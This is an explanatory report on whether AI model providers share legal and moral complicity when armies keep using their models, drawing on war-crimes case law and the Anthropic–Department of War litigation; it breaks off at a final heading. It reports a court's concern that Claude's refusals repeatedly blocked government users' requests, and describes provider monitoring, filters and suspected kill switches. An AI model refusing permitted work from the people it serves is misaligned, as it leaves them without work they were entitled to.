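# The moral and legal complicity of AI model providers in continuing military use

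## The question and the terms it needs

Complicity is the responsibility that a person or company bears for helping someone else commit a wrong. Courts and philosophers have long applied the idea to businesses that supply armies. A new kind of supplier is the model provider, a company that develops an AI model and supplies it to a customer, directly or through another contractor. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), a briefing by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites reports that AI systems developed and supported by companies were used in attacks in Gaza, Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela. Few cases have been publicly reported so far, but Bruun and Bo expect companies to become more deeply involved, since many AI products will need constant monitoring, updates and refinement from the supplier while in use.

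Suppose an army uses a supplier's product to commit a wrong. Is the supplier more responsible if it keeps serving that army than if it had made a single sale and left?

Lawyers are now working on related questions. *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026), published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog in October, examines whether providers of AI targeting systems could be criminally liable under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The Asser Institute's *Who builds the war machine?* (2026), an announcement of a public debate in Amsterdam on 1 December, lists several ways companies contribute to military technology: they build AI tools for military decisions, provide cloud computing, and may work alongside armed forces. Some of these contributions end on delivery, but others continue for as long as the contract lasts.

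### Principal and accomplice

The principal is the person, unit or state that commits the wrong. The accomplice helps the principal and shares responsibility for the wrong without committing it directly. *Complicity* (Stewart, 2014), a comparative survey of the criminal law, gives the example of a bank clerk who tells a robber the code to the vault in exchange for a cut of the takings. She has no part in the planning, is not at the bank on the day of the robbery and takes nothing from the vault. Under the traditional rule, a court that finds her complicit still convicts her of the robbery itself rather than a lesser offence.

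Ruggie (2008), the UN's special representative on business and human rights, wrote in *Clarifying the Concepts of "Sphere of influence" and "Complicity"* that complicity means a company "knowingly contributed to another's abuse of human rights". Such accusations are common. Of 320 allegations against companies that UN staff had mapped for him, 41 per cent concerned indirect involvement of this sort.

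Ruggie's line contains the two elements of every complicity test: conduct ("contributed"), which is what the helper did, and state of mind ("knowingly"), which is what the helper knew or wanted while doing it. Courts look for some version of both, but they disagree about how much the help must matter and whether the helper must want the wrong to happen or only know about it.

Almost any conduct can make someone an accomplice. Stewart mentions supplying weapons, driving the getaway car and cheering from the edge of the crowd. Doing nothing can too, but only if the person has a legal duty to act, like a policeman outside a bank who helps a robber by choosing not to arrest him. A bystander who does nothing and has no such duty is not an accomplice, even if he is glad the robbery succeeded.

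A supplier that keeps serving the army could be more responsible than a one-time seller in either of two ways. It might be complicit when the seller is not, or both might be complicit and the continuing supplier might deserve more of the blame. Criminal courts treat these questions separately, first deciding whether a defendant is an accomplice at all and then considering degree at sentencing. Legal systems differ on the second step. An English statute of 1861 makes accomplices liable to the same punishment as principals, while German courts may give someone who merely aided a crime at most three quarters of the maximum penalty. Moral judgement has no such clear threshold for complicity, and differences in degree of blame matter more there.

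The person who pulls the trigger is usually the principal, but Stewart points to cases in which that person is the innocent instrument of a mastermind, and it would be perverse to call the mastermind a mere helper. German theorists therefore identify the principal by asking who controlled the criminal act. In a military deployment, that will ordinarily be the people who choose and approve the targets, which leaves the provider as a possible accomplice. A company whose own staff effectively decided whom to attack might be a principal instead.

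### Someone else's wrong

Lawyers call an accomplice's liability derivative because it depends on someone else committing a crime. As Stewart puts it, "No crime, no complicity". If a woman sends a crowbar to a friend in prison so that he can break out, and he dies before it arrives, she is not complicit in any crime, even though she did everything she could to help. According to *Rethinking Accomplice Liability* (Capps 2024), the law in every American jurisdiction punishes an accomplice for the principal's acts and not for her own help.

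Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another because of their relationship alone. Derivative liability, the kind an accomplice bears, requires that she did something herself and made a blameworthy choice in doing it. A company is therefore not complicit in an army's crimes just because the army is its customer.

The rule also does not require that the principal be convicted. English law dropped that condition in 1848. A modern American draft, the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Report 22*, would let a court convict an accomplice on proof that the offence took place, even if the principal had never been prosecuted or had been acquitted. A supplier could thus be convicted even if the soldiers it helped were never tried, as long as the prosecution proved what the soldiers had done.

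AI can make it harder to establish the crime that complicity requires. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, points out that help must result in a crime, that a crime needs a guilty state of mind, and that a machine has none on the prevailing legal view. If a fully autonomous system carried out an entire attack and no human had the required intent or awareness, there would be no principal, and so no accomplice, even if civilians died. This changes if a person uses the system to commit a crime, or helps to build one that other people use criminally. One of his hypothetical cases falls in between: a general deploys an autonomous weapon despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school. Whether the general has committed a crime, and therefore whether a provider could be complicit in the strike, depends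 on the law that applies, since the required state of mind can range from intent down to recklessness.

Some scholars would drop the requirement. Christopher Kutz, as Stewart reports him, holds that the essence of complicity is raising the risk of a wrong, so the only real question is whether the help was of a type that could make a difference. On this view, the bank clerk is guilty even if the robber never uses her code. England and Wales moved partly towards this view in 2007 by creating separate offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which apply even if no one commits the crime. Stewart objects that a separate offence of "criminal facilitation" would grossly understate the guilt of the men who supplied poison gas to Auschwitz. Most legal systems still hold a helper complicit only in a wrong that someone committed, and the rest of the argument assumes this.

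Helping a lawful military operation is therefore not legal complicity. A soldier who kills an enemy fighter within the laws of war commits no crime, so the company whose model helped find the fighter has no crime to be complicit in. (Launching an aggressive war is itself an international crime, but only leaders who control a state's actions can commit it.) The moral question is more open. Some philosophers hold that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause wrong the people they kill, even when they follow the laws of war. If these philosophers are right, a company that supplies the unjust side may be helping to commit a grave wrong, even though no court would hold it accountable. Others think that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight, and on their view a company that helps with a lawful strike deserves much less blame.

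The everyday use of "complicity" is looser still. The official commentary to the UN Guiding Principles, the main international standard on business and human rights, distinguishes legal from non-legal complicity. In the non-legal sense, people may regard a company as complicit because it seems to benefit from another party's abuse (Global NAPs, *Guiding Principle 17*). The International Commission of Jurists (2008) found considerable confusion about where the concept ends and when legal liability begins, and had asked a panel of eight jurists to clarify both. Benefit alone is weak ground for a charge of complicity, because a company can profit from a wrong it did nothing to cause. The rest of this report therefore considers only contribution, for both moral and legal complicity.

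### Who could be the accomplice

"The provider" is shorthand for several possible defendants. Coco describes a problem of many hands, in which programmers, engineers, companies, soldiers and political leaders all contribute to an AI system, making it hard to identify one responsible person. Four parties matter most on the supply side. The company signs the contract and is paid. Its officers decide to accept the customer and later to renew the contract. Its engineers adapt and update the model. There may also be an integrator, a contractor that builds the model into a larger military system and deals with the army directly.

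The people and companies involved in supplying a model can differ in what they do and what they know. An engineer might improve the model every week without knowing who uses it, while a company officer might read about unlawful strikes but never work on the code. A finding against one of them does not settle the case against another. An integrator is usually closer to the strike than the provider, but distance alone is not a defence, because international tribunals have accepted that help can be remote from the crime in both place and time.

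Whether the company can be a defendant depends on the court. *Of Code and Consequence*, an article on AI and incitement to genocide, recounts that the states negotiating the Rome Statute rejected a proposal to cover companies. Some thought corporate crime was incompatible with the court they envisioned, and many national legal systems had no such concept. The court can therefore try only individuals. The Zyklon B case after the Second World War, in which Bruno Tesch and two others were tried for supplying the gas, is a precedent for charging them. National law can reach further. According to the commentary to the Guiding Principles, a number of countries allow criminal liability for businesses, and victims can typically bring civil claims as well.

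A separate rule for states, Article 16 of the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), makes a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if the aiding state knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state committed it.

### Four suppliers

In a hypothetical case, four suppliers each deliver to the same armed force on 1 January, and a targeting unit in that force uses what they supply.

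Supplier A sells servers and has no further dealings with the customer. Supplier B sells the same servers with a maintenance contract. Supplier C delivers a sealed copy, meaning a model on the customer's own closed network that C cannot see into or change from outside, and replaces it with a newer version each quarter. Supplier D offers a hosted service, meaning it runs the model on its own machines and answers the customer's requests as they arrive. The customer sends 10,000 requests a day, of which 200 (2 per cent) come from the targeting unit.

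On 1 June, a credible report says that the unit is using such systems in unlawful strikes, which continue until 31 August. Complicity requires a wrong by the principal, and these strikes are that wrong. The report gives all four suppliers a reason to think about what they are doing.

| Supplier | Delivers on 1 January | Does afterwards | Does from 1 June to 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Servers | Nothing | Nothing |
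| B | The same servers | Maintains them | Goes on maintaining them |
| C | A sealed copy of a model | Replaces it each quarter | Replaces it once, on 1 July |
| D | Access to a hosted service | Answers 10,000 requests a day | Answers 18,400 requests from the unit |

By the time the report appears, D has answered about 30,000 requests from the unit. A acted only once, five months earlier, while the other three are still acting. Anyone who blames A for its behaviour over the summer must therefore blame it for an omission, such as failing to ask for the servers back, and the law punishes omissions only where there was a duty to act.

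It is tempting to compare A with D and conclude that AI companies bear more responsibility than hardware companies. But A and D differ in two ways at once. One sells hardware and the other software, and one has finished while the other continues. B is in the example to pull these apart. A and B sell identical machines, so any difference in their responsibility must come from the maintenance. B and D both continue, so a difference between them must come from what each one goes on providing. (None of the four sells software once and walks away, although C comes close in the months between replacements.)

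Cases like A and B arise in practice. In *Kovalenko v. Ubiquiti*, a suit in a New York federal court, Ukrainian civilians seek to hold a networking company liable over Russian drone attacks. According to *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War*, a note on the case by the law firm Littler, they allege that the company's equipment supported the Russian command network. B's business model is also old. SIPRI notes that states have relied on private companies for maintenance and training, as well as weapons, for centuries. If continuing support adds to a supplier's responsibility, it has always added to the responsibility of ordinary arms companies that provide it.

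## What a model provider still does after delivery

To maintain Supplier B's hardware, a technician replaces a failed disk, checks the cooling and leaves. Model providers such as C and D do less familiar work. They may adapt a model to a military customer, install it, run it, monitor how people use it, replace it with newer versions and advise the customer's staff, though they need not do all of these. At each step, it matters how much the provider can see, change and stop. A supplier that sees nothing has a better claim not to know of a wrong, and one that can neither change nor stop anything has in effect finished its part, however long the contract runs.

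Most of the public evidence comes from litigation. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of War (the name the Defense Department has used since September 2025) use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department excluded Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", and two courts then disagreed on whether it could. Both had to consider what a provider can do to a model that a military already has. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August, gives the fuller technical account. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), issued by the D.C. Circuit a month later, emphasized different considerations.

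### Adapting and installing

A developer trains a model on a large body of text, then trains it further to behave in some ways and not in others. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles and has also disabled particular tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. Whoever controls the training decides much of what later users can get the model to do.

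Since March 2025 the Department has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, which it uses instead of the public version. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company was the first to supply custom models of this kind. Anthropic's complaint against the Department, quoted by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, describes the government model as "less prone to refuse requests that would be prohibited in the civilian context".

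An incident in 2025 showed why a government customer might want a provider's help after delivery. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners until the model suited the agency's work. The Northern District of California saw nothing wrong with this. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned about refusals in general, and noted that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked more than once.

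OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a stricter approach to adaptation. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the two sides reached a deal, states that the company was not supplying "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. The Department may have wanted fewer restrictions. In two documents released to The Intercept and covered in its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the Department asked OpenAI to minimise refusals. Both parties replied that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such term.

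A provider has a great deal of control while it adapts a model, because it can decline to do the work. It cannot know about particular strikes, which have not happened yet, but it does learn what sort of work the customer has in mind. If it makes the model more willing to answer questions about weapons, it must expect the customer to ask them. Supplier A never tailored its product in this way, since it sold servers that a hospital could also have bought.

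Anthropic plays a small part in installing the model. It hands the model to the Department or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract. The Department and the cloud companies that will host the model then test it for security and evaluate its behaviour before anyone may use it in operations. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations, but it responds to the Department's feedback and requests.

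A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers. Answering questions does not alter those numbers, so an installed model cannot degrade or change by itself. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Department's case against Anthropic, warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is in place, and that nothing in the Department's file explained how it could disable one. By the summer the government had backed away from the claim.

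Anthropic's position is therefore close to that of supplier C.

### Running and monitoring

Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. Each answer requires a new computation on someone's machines. C's customer runs its own inference, while D runs it for the customer. Claude Gov reaches the Department through other companies' platforms, so Anthropic does not control the computers that run inference for the Department.

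OpenAI says its deployment is "cloud-only" and keeps its models off edge devices, the computers aboard a drone or vehicle. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need such a device. OpenAI does not say who owns the machines in that cloud, but it says it runs the "safety stack", the filters and checks around the model, and has full discretion over it. That control makes OpenAI more like supplier D, though perhaps not a complete match.

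The two companies differ most over monitoring. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything or affect how the model behaves. Anthropic can see neither the prompts nor the scores. If a unit spent a month asking Claude Gov for help with unlawful strikes, the government's system might record many high scores, but Anthropic would never see them.

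That leaves the usage policy, the contract terms that restrict how a customer may use a model. By January 2026, the policy for the Department was already looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Northern District of California called the policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic would have to learn of a breach from someone such as a contractor, journalist or official.

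Anthropic may have considered a more direct arrangement. According to Michael, its leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic would then have learned of a sensitive use before it took place and could have refused it, without any technical access. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

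Most of the court's technical account comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an obvious interest in appearing unable to interfere with its models, since the accusation was that it might. But the government, its opponent in the case, ran the systems and had good reason to contradict him. It offered no rebuttal, and relied on his description of the testing in its own argument. That makes the account fairly strong evidence about Claude on the Department's systems in 2026. Other providers may have different arrangements.

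OpenAI claims to see more, and says it can "independently verify" that the Department respects the company's three prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. To do this it runs and updates classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers as permitted or forbidden. It also has security-cleared staff "in the loop", although it does not explain what those staff see or whether they can halt a request. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it.

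An amendment of 2 March 2026 added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of US persons. OpenAI also reported that the Department had agreed not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, use the service without a new agreement. These changes narrow who may use the models and for what, but they have little bearing on a strike abroad, because the contract otherwise permits "all lawful purposes".

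Outsiders have no good way to check how well the filters work. In a contract amendment dated 27 February and released to The Intercept, the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was a rival in the middle of a dispute.

Even an excellent filter would have difficulty identifying requests that lead to unlawful strikes. A classifier can recognise a request to track an American citizen because the request itself shows what is wrong with it. But a request to pick out the trucks in an aerial photograph looks the same whether the trucks carry soldiers or refugees, and whether or not the commander means to check before firing. Supplier D could read all of the unit's summer requests and be unable to tell which of them led to a crime. It would still know which unit sent them, and that information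 would be useful after 1 June.

### Replacing the model

According to the Northern District of California, Anthropic can update Claude only by training a new model that completely replaces the old one. A supplier of conventional software can instead change a few lines of code and leave the rest. The cloud providers and the Department test each new Claude model in turn, giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. The Department also decides when to deploy it.

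Anthropic answered the charge that it had a back door or a remote "kill switch" by arguing that the model is static once delivered. The D.C. Circuit did not claim to have found either. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the court replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

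The judges had hinted at this when they heard the case in May. One speaker told them that AI would be "totally different" in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, suggested setting aside the idea of a real-time kill switch. He said the Department would still be worried because the model is unpredictable.

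The courts' two descriptions are compatible. The provider can do nothing to the model between replacements, but at each replacement it determines how the new model will behave, subject to the customer's tests and decision to install it. Those tests are a real check, but they cover only a sample of behaviour, and nobody can predict how a model will behave by inspecting its weights.

The courts differed mainly on the law, because they were applying different statutes. The one in California concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the D.C. Circuit's covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, with or without a bad motive. The dissenting judge objected only to this reading of the statute. CCIA, a technology industry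 association, had backed Anthropic in the case and dislikes the result.

The decision may be overturned. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court was likely to agree. But a reversal on the meaning of "manipulate" would not affect the factual point. Neither court was asked about complicity, but both gave the same account of how replacement works, and that account is useful here whichever court was right about procurement.

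On that account, supplier C has one decision to make that summer, which is whether to deliver a new version on 1 July. When the report appears on 1 June, the army is running the version C delivered in April, which C can no longer change or disable. C deliberately delivers the new version a month after that warning, having decided how the new model will behave. If C had withheld it, the army could still have continued the strikes to the end of August with the slightly older April version.

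So if C had refused, the unit would have gone without the improvements in one version, which it might not have needed for the strikes. Refusal would matter more over a longer period. If the D.C. Circuit is right that an army cannot make do with old models for long, a provider that stops replacing them gradually deprives the army of something it needs.

### Advising

The finding that Anthropic merely hands over its models concerns how they reach the Department's systems. Its wider relationship with the Department involved much more contact. In July 2025, the Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages. The companies were to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

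All four contracts provide for the Department and the companies to exchange information. The Department could give the companies data for testing models on military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on "operational missions and threats". The companies would brief the Department on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and comment on its AI strategy. Google would also lead seminars on responsible AI and report on how adversaries use the technology.

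Engineers and policy experts from each company would join tabletop exercises, where participants talk through an imagined crisis. The companies also had to give the Department forecasts of the risks future models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the forecasts such companies have offered so far have little evidence behind them and tend to serve the companies' own interests.

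One stated aim was the "iterative refinement" of models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A laboratory that hears in a briefing what the armed forces need can take it into account when it trains the next version. Even a company that never sees a prompt may learn a good deal from these briefings about what its customer is trying to do.

The published contract terms indicate that the laboratories agreed to a continuing exchange with the armed forces about how to use their products, but they do not establish which briefings took place or what anyone said in them. The government also redacted much of the material, including the items that later amendments added to the Department's order. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, read the contracts as showing engineers "working in lockstep" with the Department to build systems for surveillance,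 targeting and killing. That may prove true of some of the work, but the published terms do not establish it.

OpenAI has also agreed to send people. Under the amendment of 27 February, its engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations. An engineer there could learn things about targets that no classifier would report. She might not be free to tell OpenAI, because classified information may go only to people cleared to receive it. But she could still stop helping, whereas no one at C can stop the customer from using the copy already on its network.

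Anthropic's engineers kept a role even after the Department excluded the company. In March 2026 Anthropic offered to keep providing its models at nominal cost, "with continuing support from our engineers", for as long as the move to another supplier required and the government allowed. The Department had given its own offices 180 days to remove Claude, so it evidently could not stop using Claude immediately, even though it was calling Anthropic a risk to national security.

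### The F-35

Militaries also depend on suppliers for technology other than AI. The federal court for the Northern District of California observed that many vendors of defence software could slip unwanted functions into their updates. Weapons can need even more support than software.

The F-35 is a fighter aircraft that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. The countries that fly it share a pool of spare parts, and its software is updated repeatedly. An update can correct a fault or let the aircraft use a new weapon, so support for the F-35 also changes what it can do.

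Early in 2025, some Europeans began to worry that Washington could remotely disable their F-35s. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that a kill switch existed. Critics replied that the United States hardly needed one, because it could withhold parts and software instead. The D.C. Circuit gave Anthropic much the same answer, that a supplier without a kill switch still has influence if the customer needs what it will supply later.

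The aircraft depends on its supplier more than a sealed model does in one respect, because its parts wear out and a fleet without spares shrinks as jets wait for repair. C's customer could keep the April version for years on any machines able to run it, and the model would work as well as it did at first, although it would fall behind newer models and lack information about recent events. Someone who thinks that continuing support makes a supplier more responsible should therefore be at least as concerned about spare parts as about C's quarterly deliveries.

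The comparison with Lockheed Martin fails for supplier D because D computes every answer the targeting unit receives, when the unit asks for it, whereas Lockheed Martin does not fly the missions. The closest equivalent in hardware would be a contractor whose technicians operated the aircraft's sensors on each flight. Armies sometimes hire contractors for jobs like that, but it is a different business from selling and maintaining aircraft.

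D can also refuse the targeting unit's requests and keep answering everyone else's, if it can tell them apart. C cannot do this because its sealed copy serves everyone on the customer's network, so withholding the next version would affect the supply clerks as well as the targeting unit. B is in the same position if the whole force shares its servers.

The table below shows each supplier's position after delivery, assuming that D can read the requests it answers. A customer with secrets might not allow this.

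| Supplier | Sight | Control | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: servers sold once | None | None | None, beyond refusing new orders |
| B: servers with maintenance | The condition of the machines, and perhaps how heavily the customer uses them | The parts it repairs or replaces | Can end repairs; the servers run until something fails |
| C: sealed copy, replaced each quarter | No requests; only what the customer or its own staff report | The behaviour of the next version, but not of the installed one | Can withhold the next version; the installed one keeps working |
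| D: hosted service | Requests, answers and probably which unit is asking | The model and its filters, at any time | Can refuse one request, one unit or the whole customer, at once |

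## How much help counts

Suppliers B, C and D all help the army while the unlawful strikes continue, as does the company that sells coffee to the targeting unit. Courts distinguish an accomplice from the coffee seller partly by what each knew and partly by how much their help mattered to the crime.

The most widely used test comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the UN court that tried crimes from the Balkan wars of the 1990s. In 1998 it convicted Anto Furundžija, a Bosnian Croat commander who had interrogated a woman while another soldier raped her. The trial judges held that an accomplice must give "practical assistance, encouragement, or moral support", and that this must have a substantial effect on the crime. The tribunal's appeal judges later endorsed the formula, as IRMCT's *Aiding and abetting* records. (The IRMCT is the body that took over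 the tribunal's remaining work, and it keeps a database of rulings.)

Model providers give practical assistance. Convictions for encouragement mostly concern people with authority near the scene, such as an official whose silent presence at a killing showed the killers that he approved. A software company on another continent is rarely in that position.

### Help the crime did not need

Prosecutors do not have to show that the crime would have failed without the help. In the Blaškić case (2004), the appeal judges held that prosecutors need not prove a "cause-effect relationship" between the help and the crime, or that the help was a "condition precedent", meaning that the crime could not have happened without it. Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, quotes the trial judges in the Brđanin case as saying that the help need not have caused the principal's act but must have had a substantial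 effect on the crime.

This sounds contradictory, since it is hard to see how help can have an effect without causing anything. The sensible reading is that the help must have played a real part in how the crime happened, even if the crime would have happened anyway.

Suppose three traders each sell a truck to a militia. The militia spreads its men over all three trucks, drives to a village and kills the people there. Two trucks would have been enough, so no single trader's truck was necessary. A court that convicted only those whose help was necessary would have to acquit all three, even though the killers arrived in the trucks they sold. It would also have to guess what the militia would have done if one trader had refused, and any supplier with competitors could say that somebody else would have made the sale.

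An accomplice's help also need not have a large effect compared with other people's. Vidoje Blagojević commanded a Bosnian Serb brigade near Srebrenica and let others use its men and equipment in crimes against the Muslims captured there. The trial judges found his contribution substantial, though they also found that he was not one of the major participants and that the interior ministry's police had played the main role in transporting the refugees. The appeal judges agreed that it was substantial. His co-defendant Dragan Jokić had committed his own brigade's resources to digging mass graves. The appeal judges added that an accomplice who knowingly takes part cannot excuse himself by saying he was only performing his "routine duties". An engineer who ships a new model every quarter could not rely on that excuse either, if the other elements of complicity were present.

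Courts do look at what would have happened otherwise when they blame someone for failing to act. The appeal judges in the Popović case (2015) said an omission has a substantial effect if the crime would have been substantially less likely had the accused acted. Supplier A probably had no legal duty to act over the summer, so a case against it would have to rest on the January delivery.

"Substantial" remains vague. The judges call it a "fact-based inquiry" and have never set a numerical threshold. They have said that a substantial contribution must be greater than the "significant" contribution that makes someone a member of a joint criminal enterprise, a group pursuing a shared criminal plan. This gives a lawyer advising a model provider little guidance.

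### Must the help be aimed at the crime?

Any army at war needs ammunition, fuel and computers, and it may use them for both lawful and unlawful operations. The defendant had won the case that was, for about a year, the leading authority on suppliers to such an army.

Momčilo Perišić became the most senior officer of the Yugoslav Army in August 1993. Across the border, the Bosnian Serb army was besieging Sarajevo, and in July 1995 it captured Srebrenica and killed thousands of men and boys. According to the ICTY's *Perišić Appeal Judgement* (2013), the Yugoslav Army supplied the Bosnian Serb army with rifles, machine guns, cannons, mortar shells, mines and rockets, often free of charge, and helped it with training and communications. It also lent the Bosnian Serbs officers and soldiers. Perišić persuaded his political superiors to create a personnel centre that handled those men's salaries,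 housing and medical care while they served in Bosnia.

The trial judges convicted him because they found that this support had a substantial effect on the crimes in Sarajevo and Srebrenica, and that he knew about them. A majority of the appeal judges reversed the convictions because the prosecution had not proved specific direction, the requirement that the help be aimed at the crimes themselves and not at the war effort in general.

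The Perišić majority took the phrase from the 1999 Tadić case, in which the appeal judges described an accomplice's acts as "specifically directed" towards a particular crime. They were distinguishing an accomplice from a member of a joint criminal enterprise, who need only further the common plan in some way. Many later judgments repeated the words. But in 2009 the appeal judges wrote that specific direction was "not an essential ingredient" of complicity, and in December 2012, less than three months before the Perišić ruling, they saw no good reason to depart from that. The majority treated the 2009 statement as a passing remark that was not meant to change the law.

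The majority also explained why so few judgments had discussed the requirement. Most of the accomplices the tribunal had convicted were close to the crime. One guarded seven prisoners so that they could not escape, and another led a man to the room where others tortured him. The purpose of such help was clear without a separate inquiry. But if the helper was far away, it thought the prosecution must prove explicitly that the help was directed at the crime.

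The judges then looked for proof against Perišić. The Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war as well as committing crimes, so aid to it was not necessarily aid to crime. Minutes of Yugoslavia's defence council showed its members discussing costs, salaries and shortages, with no sign of a policy to assist the crimes. The weapons were of types that armies use lawfully. Some went to units that committed crimes, but the supplies were spread across many parts of Bosnia. The trial judges had not found it proved that the bullets and shells recovered from the crime scenes came from Yugoslavia. The majority treated Perišić's knowledge and the quantity he sent only as circumstantial evidence. It held that it could not convict him because he could reasonably be seen as supporting the general war effort.

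A serious worry lies behind the ruling. Perišić's lawyers argued that if the law did not require specific direction, anyone who helped the Bosnian Serbs fight at all would be an accomplice to their crimes. Most armies commit some crimes in a long war, and their allies usually hear of them. If knowledge and a substantial effect are enough, a defence minister who keeps arming an ally may be at risk of prosecution.

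But the majority's answer protects too many people, because almost any shipment to an army that does anything lawful has a possible innocent explanation. The prosecution had argued that attacks on civilians were so central to the Bosnian Serb strategy that Perišić could not have supported only its legitimate part, and the trial judges had found the strategy "inextricably linked" to those crimes. Judge Liu, the only dissenter on this point, thought Perišić's large-scale help was a prime example of the conduct that the law of complicity is meant to cover.

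It is also unclear whether specific direction concerns the helper's conduct or state of mind. The majority classed it as part of the conduct but conceded that the two may be closely related. Mugambi Jouet, a legal scholar, reads the ruling to mean that knowledge is "essentially irrelevant" without evidence that the helper specifically intended the crimes. That is a natural reading, because supplies such as mortar shells are not directed at anything in particular until someone decides what they are for.

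The majority left room to convict some suppliers of dual-use goods. *Aid "Specifically Directed" to Facilitate War Crimes*, a comment critical of the ruling, mentions a commentator who thought the men who supplied Zyklon B would have been acquitted under the new standard. But the majority cited that case as one in which the conviction rested on more than supply. The gas had lawful uses, but there was evidence that the defendants had arranged training for SS units in using it to kill people in confined spaces. A model provider would do something comparable if, at a targeting unit's request, it retrained a model to stop warning that a building was a hospital.

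### The courts that rejected the requirement

In September 2013, seven months after the Perišić ruling, the Special Court for Sierra Leone decided the appeal of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia. Taylor had supplied arms, ammunition and other support to rebels in Sierra Leone who murdered, raped and mutilated civilians. The appeal judges upheld his conviction and refused to require specific direction. Their test, quoted in the critical comment on Perišić, was whether the help "had a substantial effect on the commission of each charged crime".

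The ICTY's own appeal judges followed in January 2014, in the Šainović case. Vladimir Lazarević, a Yugoslav general whose corps had taken part in expelling Albanians from Kosovo, relied on specific direction in his appeal. Most of the judges reviewed the earlier cases and national laws again and concluded that customary international law (the unwritten law that binds all states) did not require specific direction. They expressly rejected the approach in Perišić. The tribunal refused the prosecution's request to reopen Perišić's case, so his acquittal stands.

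The change in approach also affected two senior officials of Serbia's State Security Service. Trial judges had relied on specific direction in acquitting them in May 2013. The appeal judges overturned the acquittals in 2015, and a retrial ended with convictions in 2021.

Coco and Gal call the Perišić approach controversial in *Losing Direction*. It is now also the minority position. A provider's lawyer can still cite the ruling, but would have to explain why a court should prefer it to Taylor and Šainović.

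The two approaches require the prosecution to prove different things against a supplier of general support. Under Perišić, a company that serves a whole army on ordinary terms is fairly safe from conviction, even if it does so for years and knows that some of its units are committing crimes. The prosecution would need evidence linking the help specifically to the crimes, such as a special version of the product for the guilty unit. Under Taylor and Šainović, the supplier can be convicted even if most of the customer's activities are lawful, but the prosecution must prove that the help had a substantial effect on each crime charged and that the supplier had the necessary knowledge.

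The judges in Charles Taylor's case found that terrorising civilians was part of the rebels' strategy, so they could readily treat help to the rebels as a whole as help to their crimes. By contrast, an army that fights mostly within the law might strike 500 targets in a summer, ten of them unlawfully, and a company could contribute a great deal to the campaign without contributing to those ten strikes. A court that does not require help to be specifically directed at the crimes therefore has to examine more closely how the help affected them.

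### The International Criminal Court

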